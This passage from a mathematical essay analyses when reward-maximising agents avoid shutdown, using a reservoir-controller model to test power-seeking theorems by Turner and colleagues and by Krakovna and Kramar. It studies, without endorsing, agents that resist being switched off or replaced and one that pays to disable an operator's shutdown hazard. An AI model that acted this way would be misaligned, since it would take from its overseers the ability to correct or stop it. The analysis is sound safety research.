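so its gain is 1 and its bias is −2, for the two steps it spends outside the band. A second machine tosses a coin before each step of filling, pumps hard on heads and holds the level on tails. It needs four steps on average, so its gain is also 1 but its bias is −4. Both machines are average-optimal from an empty reservoir, but only the first is optimal at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

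Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe average optimality as "often too asymptotic" for this kind of reason. A series of increasingly strict tests leads from average optimality to Blackwell optimality. A policy passes the first if it maximises the gain, and the second if it also has the highest bias among the policies that tie on gain. Further tests use the later terms of the expansion.

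Turner and colleagues use both readings. They define the set of optimal policies at $\gamma=1$ as the limit of the discounted-optimal sets, which is the Blackwell reading. Their comparison of two actions in Proposition 6.9 relies on that definition when $\gamma=1$. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 use average optimality, so the paper's broadest claim about shutdown depends on the less selective criterion.

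### What carries over to discount factors just below 1

Real agents that discount at all have a discount factor below 1. A result at $\gamma=1$ is useful for them only if it also holds for $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in $\gamma$ up to and including 1. For any fixed policy, the value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ changes at a bounded rate as $\gamma$ changes. Choosing the best policy and then averaging over reward functions preserves this bound. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma=1$, it also does at every discount factor close enough to 1.

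How close depends on the environment. An earlier version of the paper compares a state that offers an immediate choice between two final states with one that imposes a one-step wait and then offers a choice among three. With uniform random rewards, the first has POWER 2/3 at every discount factor. The second has

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

This overtakes 2/3 at $\gamma=2/3$ and reaches 3/4 at $\gamma=1$, so here the ranking at $\gamma=1$ already holds for a fairly impatient agent.

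The share of goals for which an action is optimal is harder to analyze. Turner and colleagues prove that this share converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the fraction of reward functions whose optimal policies will still change as $\gamma$ rises further shrinks to zero. But this limit concerns Blackwell optimality. They leave to future work how the average-optimal share relates to the share at discount factors near 1.

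If rewards come from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, so almost every reward function has a single best RSD from the starting state. All of its average-optimal policies end there, including its Blackwell-optimal policies. As the discount factor approaches 1, the share of goals for which an optimal agent ends up in Off therefore approaches the average-optimal share. This argument depends on a unique best RSD, and an upkeep goal often has several. In the reservoir, for example, holding level 2 forever is as good as holding level 3 forever.

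### No single threshold for all reward functions

It would be convenient if some discount factor, say 0.9999, were high enough to count as "close to 1" for every goal. No such number exists, even in the six-state reservoir. Suppose Off gives a reward of $x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, level 2 gives 1 and every other level gives 0. The reservoir starts empty. Switching off at once pays $x$ from step 1 onwards, and pumping up to level 2 pays 1 from step 2 onwards:

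$$V_{\text{off}}=\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{pump}}=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Shutdown is better exactly when $\gamma<x$. With $x=0.999$, an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ switches itself off, and it would need $\gamma$ above 0.999 to stay on. This threshold rises as $x$ approaches 1, so for any discount factor below 1, there is a goal that requires a higher one to keep the agent on. The earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper makes the same point with a four-state environment.

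The example also shows how POWER can be continuous even when behaviour changes abruptly. At $\gamma=x$, the optimal action switches from shutdown to pumping, but both actions have the same value there, so the optimal value doesn't jump.

For a single reward function, a threshold does exist. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that every finite MDP with fixed rewards has a Blackwell discount factor, above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which the ranking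 of policies in each state no longer changes.

The Blackwell discount factor can be higher than the point from which a policy stays optimal, because a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal may tie with it at a larger $\gamma$. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, worth $1$, $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$ and $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$. The first action is optimal for every $\gamma$ from 1/2 upwards, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. The third action is worth exactly 1 at $\gamma=3/4$, so someone who solved the problem there could pick it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2.

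They also show how freely rewards can move the crossing points. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing, and the other leads down a fixed chain of states with adjustable rewards. The value of the chain is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so suitable rewards can make it equal to 1 at an even number of discount factors chosen anywhere between 0 and 1. The optimal action changes at each of them, even though the transitions stay the same. Turner and colleagues use an older result to show that the order of two visit distributions by value can switch at most $2|S|+1$ times, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This limits how often the optimal policy can change in a given environment, but the last change can still be arbitrarily close to $\gamma = 1$.

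Bounding the last change requires some information about the rewards. When the rewards and transition probabilities are rational, Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound from the size of the numbers involved. For the reservoir with rewards of 0 and 1, their formula gives a threshold below roughly $1-2\times10^{-60}$. This bound covers the worst case and is very loose for the upkeep goal, whose optimal policies are the same at every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, so its Blackwell discount factor is 0.

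Any finite collection of reward functions has a common threshold, which is the highest of their individual thresholds. Each orbit is finite, so a sufficiently patient agent exists for any single orbit. The problem arises only when the claim covers all orbits at once.

Setting $\gamma$ extremely high to be safe may leave a computation with limited precision able to find only gain-optimal or bias-optimal policies, because the differences that separate the better ones are too small, according to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). Under the upkeep goal, a one-step delay loses about 1 unit out of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.999999999$, a solver would need to be accurate to one part in a billion to detect this loss.

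### One-off rewards disappear from the average

The two readings differ most for one-off goals. A one-off goal pays at most 1 in total, so the reward per step satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_{\text{one-off}}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\le 1-\gamma\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

Under the one-off goal, every policy has an average reward of 0, so filling the reservoir in two steps, never pumping and switching off immediately are all average-optimal. The theorems that rely on average optimality therefore imply no strict preference between staying on and shutting down for this goal. Under the upkeep goal, filling the reservoir and keeping it full has an average reward of 1, and switching off has an average reward of 0.

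The Blackwell reading still separates the policies. The coefficients below describe the value from an empty reservoir as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

| Goal and policy | Coefficient of $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Constant term | Coefficient of $1-\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, fill and hold | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| One-off, fill | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Either goal, switch off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-off value is $\gamma^2$, which is $1-\gamma$ times the upkeep value, so every coefficient moves one column to the right. Success appears in the gain for the upkeep goal but only in the bias for the one-off goal, where average optimality doesn't count it because it uses only the first column, the gain.

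More generally, for a policy that may fail,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]=\Pr(\tau<\infty)-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,\mathbf{1}(\tau<\infty)\big]+\dots$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the ranking of policies for a one-off goal depends first on their probability of success and then, among equally reliable ones, on speed. Switching off before the job is finished has a success probability of 0, so at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 it is worse than any policy with some chance of success.

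Suppose the machine can fill the reservoir fast, in 2 steps, with a 2 per cent chance of wrecking the pump for good, or slowly, in 12 steps, with no risk, and that nothing goes wrong after the reservoir is full. Under the one-off goal, the fast method is worth $0.98\gamma^2$ and the slow one $\gamma^{12}$, so the slow method is better when $\gamma^{10}>0.98$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.998. The upkeep goal multiplies both values by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the switching point is the same. At the limit, under average optimality, the slow method is better for the upkeep goal, by 1 to 0.98, but the two methods tie for the one-off goal.

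Maximising the bias as well as the gain recovers the slow method for the one-off goal, but it doesn't make the machine choose the faster of two methods that are both certain to succeed. If one takes 2 steps and the other takes 12, they have the same gain and the same bias, and only the next term separates them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that gain and bias optimality can be "underselective", and a one-off goal is a simple case of this.

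The strict upkeep goal is unaffected by all of this, because it involves no discounting and so there is no limit to take.

The disappearance of the one-off reward also depends partly on how the goal is encoded. The absorbing-target trick described earlier gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, so the average reward per step tends to the probability of success. With this encoding, average optimality does favour staying on until the job is finished. The two encodings have the same Blackwell-optimal policies because their values differ only by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but their averages differ because that factor grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

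Even under the first encoding, therefore, a patient agent with an unfinished one-off job loses value if it is switched off, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. It differs from an upkeep agent mainly in the size of that loss relative to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and in having nothing left to lose once the job is finished.

### The "done" flag

Applying the orbit theorems to one-off goals raises a separate problem. Adding the flag, which is either "not done" or "done", turns the six states into twelve. The reward is 1 at levels 2 and 3 while the flag is "not done", and 0 everywhere else. After one step in either of these rewarded states, the flag changes permanently to "done", so the machine collects the reward at most once.

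The theorems then permute the rewards over all twelve states, which can move a reward from a state that the machine visits at most once to one where it can remain forever. If the two rewards move to levels 2 and 3 with the flag at "done", the one-off goal becomes an upkeep goal that gives a reward of 1 per step for holding the water in the band, starting after the first arrival.

This happens in most of the orbit. There are 66 ways to place two rewards among twelve states. Starting from "empty, not done", the machine can reach and remain in nine of the states:

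- levels 0 and 1, not done
- all five levels, done
- Off with either flag

It passes through the state with level 2 and the flag at "not done" at most once, and it can never reach level 3 or 4 with the flag at "not done". Only three of the 66 placements put both rewards in these three states. Under the other 63, it can collect reward forever.

Staying on gives a strictly higher average reward than shutdown under 42 of the 66 placements in this orbit, a strictly lower one under 7, and the same under 17. The one-off goal itself is one of the ties. Staying on wins more placements only because nearly all the other members of the orbit are repeating goals, so it would be misleading to conclude that "most one-off goals" favour staying on.

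Permuting the upkeep goal in the original six-state model doesn't cause this problem, because all 15 members of its orbit are upkeep goals with different target sets. Similarly, in Turner and colleagues' example, the orbit of a reward for one state consists of the rewards for each single state. Even in the flagged model, the upkeep goal remains an upkeep goal under every permutation. It gives a reward of 1 in four of the twelve states, and only three states can't provide an endless reward, so every permutation rewards at least one state that can.

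The orbit theorems therefore suit upkeep goals naturally. For one-off goals, a fairer comparison varies only the target and always gives the reward once, on first arrival.

### Counting targets

Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten 1-cycles, one of which is shutdown, and its choice is final. The target set consists of three of the ten. There are

$$\binom{10}{3}=120$$

possible targets. Of these, $\binom{9}{3}=84$ exclude shutdown and $\binom{9}{2}=36$ include it. Under an upkeep goal, the 84 targets that exclude shutdown make it strictly better to stay on. With the other 36, the agent can collect 1 per step forever either in shutdown or in one of the other two target states, so average optimality gives a tie. No target makes shutdown strictly better in the long run. That would require a target set consisting of shutdown alone.

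A one-off goal gives the same split before completion, as long as $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1. For the 84 targets that exclude shutdown, switching off means the job never gets done. For the other 36, reaching the shutdown state counts as success. By the share-of-goals measure, then, an agent with an upkeep goal is no more opposed to shutdown than one with an unfinished one-off goal. Once the one-off goal has been achieved, the agent is indifferent to shutdown under all 120 targets.

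These counts leave out how long each option takes to reach. Suppose shutdown is one step away, the other nine states are each three steps away, and the states on the way pay nothing. For the 36 targets that include shutdown, the upkeep goal makes switching off worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and heading for another target state worth $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}=\gamma(1+\gamma)=\gamma+\gamma^2.$$

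Shutdown brings the reward two steps earlier, so under both goals the agent strictly prefers it at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. For the upkeep goal, the advantage is 1.71 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.97 at $\gamma=0.99$, and it approaches 2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it doesn't affect the average reward over infinitely many steps. For the one-off goal, the advantage is $\gamma-\gamma^3$, which is 0.171 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$, and it shrinks to zero in the same limit.

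The table shows the number of targets for which the agent strictly prefers to stay on, strictly prefers shutdown, or is indifferent. The one-off goal has not yet been completed, and its average-optimal row uses the encoding that gives reward only once.

| Criterion and distances | Upkeep: stay on / shut down / tie | One-off: stay on / shut down / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimality, any distances | 84 / 0 / 36 | 0 / 0 / 120 |
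| $0<\gamma<1$, all states equally far | 84 / 0 / 36 | 84 / 0 / 36 |
| $0<\gamma<1$, shutdown 1 step away, others 3 | 84 / 36 / 0 | 84 / 36 / 0 |
| $0<\gamma<1$, shutdown 5 steps away, others 3 | 120 / 0 / 0 | 120 / 0 / 0 |

The last three rows also give the Blackwell reading, since their preferences stay the same as the discount factor approaches 1. Distance breaks the ties and can favor either option. An off switch is usually nearby, so the third row seems the most realistic of the three.

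With three targets out of ten, the majority opposes shutdown whichever criterion we use. With larger target sets, discounting can reverse that majority. There are 210 ways to choose six of the ten states, and 126 of them include shutdown. If shutdown is one step away and the others are three, then at every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, 126 sets favour shutdown and 84 favour staying on. Under average optimality, the 126 become ties, while the other 84 still favour staying on.

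This count includes only rewards placed in the ten final states, but the theorems' orbits cover every state. The reversal can still occur in the full orbit. Suppose the starting state has two exits, one to shutdown and one to a corridor of two states that leads to the other nine final states, none of which leads back. There are then thirteen states, and 1,287 ways to choose eight of them as the target.

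- Shutdown lies outside 495 of these targets, and the agent then stays on.
- Shutdown and both corridor states lie inside 252 of them. The corridor then costs nothing, and the agent is indifferent.
- Shutdown but at most one corridor state lies inside the remaining 540, and the agent then strictly prefers shutdown.

At every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown therefore wins by 540 targets to 495. Corollary 6.14 applies to the same orbit but gives the opposite result, because all 792 targets that include shutdown are ties under average optimality. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the paths differ in length.

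So the link that Turner and colleagues leave to future work can't hold for all reward functions without a further condition. Ruling out ties would be enough for it to hold for the long-run destination, by the argument above for continuous distributions. If the ten final states all have different rewards, shutdown is the best of them in exactly one-tenth of the permutations. The share of permutations that end in shutdown therefore approaches one-tenth as $\gamma$ approaches 1, however close the off switch is.

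The reservoir machine's upkeep goal avoids this difficulty because Off lies outside its target. Switching off at level 2 gives up $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of future reward and brings no reward to offset the loss. Staying on is therefore optimal under Blackwell optimality, average optimality and every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. This result depends on the assumption that the water stops counting as "in the band" as soon as the machine is off.

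## How the model of shutdown changes the result

The reservoir machine gets no reward for being off, because the model counts Off as outside the band. Some other goals reward Off, and researchers disagree about how often the agent should collect that reward. The choice hardly matters for the reservoir machine, but it changes how many other goals favour shutdown.

### Three ways to reward being off

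Let $x$ be the reward that a goal assigns to Off. Turner and colleagues use a permanent payment: an agent that is off receives $x$ at every step from then on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use a single payment, because they treat shutdown as a state that the agent visits once. Much of reinforcement learning uses a zero payment, in which the agent receives nothing after the end, whatever happened before. Switching off now is therefore worth

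$$\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma}\ \text{(permanent)},\qquad \gamma x\ \text{(single)},\qquad 0\ \text{(zero)}.$$

Suppose a goal assigns 5 to Off, 1 to level 2 and 0 to everything else, and the water is at level 2.

| Discount factor | Hold level 2 | Off, permanent payment | Off, single payment | Off, zero payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 45 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 495 | 4.95 | 0 |

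Shutdown is better at every discount factor if it gives a permanent reward. If it gives a single reward, it is better only when $\gamma$ is below 0.8, and if it gives zero reward, it is never better.

A one-time reward of $x$ is worth the same as a permanent reward of $(1-\gamma)x$ per step, which approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So if Off gives a one-time reward, a very patient agent acts as if Off gave no reward, and stays on if its best long-run reward per step is above zero. If Off gives a permanent reward, the agent's best long-run reward per step has to be higher than the reward for Off.

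The model of shutdown also changes how many goals in an orbit favour staying on. The earlier count for the upkeep goal's orbit, ten goals for staying on and five ties, assumed that Off gives its reward at every step forever. The five ties are the goals that reward Off. If Off gives its reward only once, an agent at level 2 strictly prefers to stay on under all 15 goals when $\gamma$ is above 1/2, because those five goals also reward a water level that the agent can hold forever. If Off always gives zero reward, rewards can't be moved to it, so the orbit contains only the ten goals that favour staying on.

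The difference is larger when all six states have different rewards, say 1 to 6. If the shutdown reward is received at every step, shutdown is optimal for 120 of the 720 permutations as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If it is received only once, shutdown is optimal for none of them when $\gamma$ is above 1/2, because at least one of the three levels within a step of level 2 must have a reward of 3 or more, and receiving 3 at every step forever is then worth more than receiving 6 once.

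### Penalties can make shutdown attractive

A designer might write the upkeep goal as a penalty, with a reward of 0 for each step in the band and −1 for each step outside it. If the reward in Off is also −1 per step, this is the same goal as before, because subtracting 1 from the reward at every future step lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

If shutdown yields zero reward, the subtraction leaves the value of Off unchanged, and the machine behaves differently. From an empty reservoir, filling brings one more penalty, worth $-\gamma$, before the water reaches the band. Switching off brings no penalty, so the machine switches itself off. At level 2 it is indifferent, because holding the level brings no penalty either. If storms push the water out of the band a tenth of the time, the total discounted penalty for running is about $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which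 is 10 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.999$, so a more patient machine has a stronger reason to shut down.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. In AIXI's model, the probabilities of the next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability were assigned to a death state with reward 0 forever.

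Martin and colleagues then consider a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns death from the worst outcome into the best. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

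The same problem affects working software. In adversarial imitation learning, an algorithm learns a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and trains an agent on it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that popular algorithms implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learned rewards are about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and roughly 0 for going back from state 2 to state 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, copying the expert has a discounted return of about 0.77, but going back once before finishing has a return of about 1.06, so an agent that maximises this reward delays reaching the goal.

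Learned rewards that are always negative have the opposite effect, leading agents to end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a pair of three-state tasks for detecting these biases. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards survival does well on the first and badly on the second.

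Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by also learning a reward, $r$, for the state after an episode ends. They derive a closed formula for that state's total value, $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, which again amounts to receiving $r$ at every step forever. They found this formula much less stable in training.

### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Krakovna and Kramar use the one-time reward in a theorem about trained agents. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. A goal is *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always have a coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible. When the designers move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the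 end.

Suppose the agent enters a state that it never visited in training. One action always leads to shutdown, and the others lead to more new states, from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. The proof has to show that most training-compatible goals make shutdown suboptimal here.

The agent received no rewards from the new states during training, so swapping the rewards of two new states turns one training-compatible goal into another. We can therefore group the compatible goals into orbits.

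The next step compares shutdown with recurrent states, meaning states to which some policy returns with probability 1. The expected discounted visit count of a recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$ is

$$N_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

where the agent starts from the new state, goes to $s_{\text{rec}}$ and keeps returning to it. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ rises towards 1, so $N_\gamma$ approaches the expected number of visits without discounting. That number is infinite, so $N_\gamma$ eventually exceeds 1.

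For example, suppose the agent first reaches the state at step 10 and then returns every 5 steps. Then

$$N_\gamma=\gamma^{9}+\gamma^{14}+\gamma^{19}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{9}}{1-\gamma^{5}}.$$

The count is 0.95 at $\gamma=0.9$, passes 1 near $\gamma=0.903$ and reaches 18.6 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the agent can reach a state in one step and stay there, the count is instead $1/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1 at every discount factor above 0.

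Next comes the swap. Let shutdown pay $r_{\text{off}}$ and the recurrent state $r_{\text{rec}}$, and suppose shutdown is optimal. Visiting the recurrent state repeatedly is worth at least $\gamma r_{\text{rec}}N_\gamma$, since no other reward on the way is negative. Therefore

$$\gamma r_{\text{off}}\;\ge\;\gamma r_{\text{rec}}N_\gamma .$$

When $N_\gamma$ is above 1, this implies that $r_{\text{off}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{rec}}$, apart from one exception discussed below. After the two rewards trade places, the recurrent state pays the larger one repeatedly and shutdown pays the smaller one once:

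$$\gamma r_{\text{off}}N_\gamma\;>\;\gamma r_{\text{off}}\;>\;\gamma r_{\text{rec}} .$$

Swapping shutdown's larger reward with the reward of a recurrent state whose count is above 1 makes shutdown no longer optimal. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown yields $n$ goals that don't. No two of these swaps produce the same goal, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. A higher discount factor increases $n$ by bringing more states' counts above 1.

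From level 2 of the reservoir, $n$ is 3 when $\gamma$ is at most 1/2, because levels 0 and 4 are two steps away. When $\gamma$ is above 1/2, $n$ is 5, and the guaranteed majority rises from 3/4 to 5/6. The share of the orbit that avoids shutdown is exactly 5/6 if only one of the six states has a positive reward, but it can be higher than this lower bound. If the rewards are 1 to 6, the whole orbit avoids shutdown.

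Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new one.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result is analytic and not experimental, and that it replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility.

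The result depends on the ban on negative rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −0.5 once and every water level gives −1 per step. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and level 2, shutdown gives −1 once and level 2 gives −0.5 per step. Any agent with $\gamma$ above 1/2 still prefers shutdown, because staying at a water level brings a loss at every step, while shutdown brings only one.

The claim that swapped goals stay training-compatible also seems to need a further condition. Suppose that in training the agent always stayed in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and never used an exit leading to the new state. Staying is optimal for a patient agent whose goal gives 5 once for shutdown and 0 in the other new states. If a swap moves the 5 to a new state where the agent can remain, leaving becomes better than staying, so the swapped goal no longer explains what the agent did in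 training. The listed assumptions rule out moving from the new states back to the training states, but not from the training states to the new ones. The proof works if no action left unused in training leads to the new states.

### The tie at zero

The only exception in the swap arises when every reward the agent can still reach is 0. All actions, including shutdown, are then optimal, but the proof's strict inequality would require 0 to be greater than 0. Swapping two zeros changes nothing, so shutdown remains optimal afterwards. There are no other exceptions because the inequality holds whenever shutdown has a reward greater than 0, and if shutdown is optimal with a reward of 0, no reachable state can have a higher one.

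The theorem's definition of a majority compares how many goals make each option strictly better, leaving out ties, so the fraction $n/(n+1)$ is a share of the goals without a tie. If the agent breaks ties in favour of shutdown, the theorem fails for the goal that assigns 0 reward everywhere, which is the only member of its orbit.

An agent with a one-off goal faces such a tie once the job is done, so ties are more than a technicality here, even though a continuous reward distribution would rule them out.

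Before the job is done, the theorem also doesn't apply, but for a different reason. A one-off goal gives reward only on the first arrival, at step $\tau$, so the relevant count is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau-1}]$, which can't exceed 1. The condition therefore fails at every discount factor.

The agent may still avoid shutdown, but the threshold now depends on the rewards. Suppose the job pays 1 at step 10 and shutdown pays $x$ once. If the agent can shut down only now or never, it stays on when

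$$\gamma^{9}>x .$$

With $x=0.5$, this requires $\gamma$ above about 0.926, and with $x=0.99$, above about 0.9989. With $x=1$ or more, the agent shuts down at every discount factor below 1.

If the off switch remains available, the agent can finish the job and then switch itself off at step 11, so it collects both rewards. It then stays on when

$$\gamma^{9}>x\,(1-\gamma^{10}).$$

For $x=0.5$ the threshold falls to about 0.889. Even when the reward for shutdown is ten times the reward for the job, an agent with $\gamma$ above about 0.990 finishes first, because it discounts the delayed shutdown reward only slightly. If the agent instead receives the shutdown reward at every step while it is off, finishing first means giving up ten steps of that reward, so as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent finishes first only if $x$ is below 1/10. In the reservoir model $x$ is 0, and under all three conventions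 the one-off machine stays on until the reservoir is full, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

### What happens to the water

All three conventions set the reward for being off without regard to the state the agent leaves behind. This is a serious omission for an upkeep goal, because the goal is about the water, which is still there after the machine stops.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives the usual informal reason for avoiding shutdown, which is that an agent trained on an open-ended game will probably avoid ending it because it can't affect its reward afterwards. But an agent can lose influence over its reward and still receive it. Suppose the reservoir has no leaks and stays at level 2 unaided. If the goal counts the level whether or not the machine is on, staying on and shutting down are both worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so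 shutting down loses nothing under the upkeep goal. Shutting down while the reservoir is empty still loses a great deal of value, so the incentive to avoid shutdown lasts only until the water reaches the band, as it does for a one-off goal.

In the original reservoir, by contrast, the water drops one level per step once the pump stops. If the machine switches off at level 2, the water spends no further steps in the band. At level 3 it spends one more, and at level 4 two. Counting these steps adds at most $\gamma+\gamma^2$, which is less than 2, to the value of shutdown, so for a patient machine it was harmless to treat Off as outside the band.

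Between these extremes, suppose that after shutdown the water has a probability $\lambda$ per step of leaving the band for good. The upkeep goal still collects

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}(1-\lambda)^{k}=\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)}.$$

Without discounting, this is $1/\lambda-1$, so the average time left in the target is at most $1/\lambda$ steps, however patient the agent is. With $\lambda=0.01$, the water stays in the band for an average of about 100 steps.

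| Discount factor | Stay on | Switch off | Loss from shutdown | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 90 | 909 | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 98 | 9,901 | 99% |

At $\gamma=0.9$ the machine's horizon is ten steps. The water will probably stay in the band that long even if the machine is shut down, so the machine has little reason to avoid shutdown. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the horizon is 10,000 steps, and the time the water stays in the band after shutdown hardly matters. Slow decay therefore weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown only for agents whose horizon is short compared with $1/\lambda$.

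### Replacement by a successor

Operators who switch off a pump controller often install another one. Suppose the present machine keeps the water in the band for a share $a$ of the time, and its successor would do so for a share $a'$. The long-run difference between staying on and being replaced is about

$$\frac{a-a'}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the machine manages 95 per cent and its successor would manage 90, staying on is worth about 5 more than being replaced at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 50 more at $\gamma=0.999$. If the successor would manage 99 per cent, the differences are about −4 and −40, so replacement is the better outcome for the machine's goal. Greater patience makes the difference larger, but its sign depends on which of the two does the job better.

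A slow handover can change this for less patient machines. Suppose the better successor takes 20 steps to install, and the water is outside the band all that time. The present machine should accept replacement if

$$\gamma^{20}\times 0.99>0.95,$$

or $\gamma$ is above about 0.9979. At $\gamma=0.99$ it would lose about 14 units by being replaced, but at $\gamma=0.999$ it would gain about 20. A higher discount factor here removes the reason to avoid shutdown, because the cost of the gap is limited and the benefit of better upkeep continues indefinitely.

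A single step outside the band during the handover makes the strict upkeep goal fail, however good the successor is. A one-off goal can still be achieved after such a gap. If the machine would finish the job with probability $s$ and its successor with probability $s'$, the difference in value between staying on and handing over tends to $s-s'$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Its sign also depends on which of them does the job better, but its size never exceeds 1.

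The machine may also be unsure whether a successor will arrive. If it expects one with probability 1/2, a successor that would hold the band 99 per cent of the time counts as $a'=0.495$. Replacement then looks much worse than staying on at 95 per cent, even though the successor would hold the band more reliably. An operator could remove this reason for avoiding shutdown without changing the machine's goal, by making the replacement credible.

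The orbit theorems don't reflect any of this. Suppose a reliable successor always returns the water to level 2, and let each state record both the water level and whether the present machine is on. The machine can stay on and settle at any of five levels, or it can switch off, which leads to level 2 under its successor. If the ten states all have different rewards, a patient machine ends up switched off under 1/6 of the permutations of those rewards, the same share as when shutdown left the reservoir to drain. But a machine that is already holding level 2, and whose goal is to keep the water in the band, no longer has any reason to avoid being switched off.

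## How much each goal gives up to avoid shutdown, and for how long

If no successor takes over after a shutdown, the reservoir machine loses every reward it would still have earned. Suppose an operator switches it off with probability $p$ at each step, and the machine can give up some reward once to remove this hazard permanently, say by rerouting a cable. The most it should give up is the value of its future without the hazard minus the value with it. As in the original model, the water counts as out of the band once the machine is off.

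### The price of removing the hazard

A machine that already holds level 2 earns 1 at step $t$ if it is still running, which has probability $(1-p)^t$. Its future is therefore worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ without the hazard and $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$ with it, and the price is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}=\frac{\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-p))}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value with the hazard approaches $1/p$, the average number of steps the machine runs, while the value without it grows without limit. So for any hazard above zero, the amount the machine would give up to avoid it also grows without limit. With a hazard of one in a million per step, that amount is about 1 at $\gamma=0.999$ and about 9,091 at $\gamma=0.99999$.

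A one-off goal that needs $N$ more steps is worth $\gamma^N$ if the machine is sure to survive, and $\gamma^N(1-p)^N$ if it has to get through $N$ steps of hazard. The price is

$$\gamma^N\bigl(1-(1-p)^N\bigr),$$

which can't exceed 1, because the machine has only one unit of reward to lose.

The two formulas are closely related. The upkeep price equals

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr),$$

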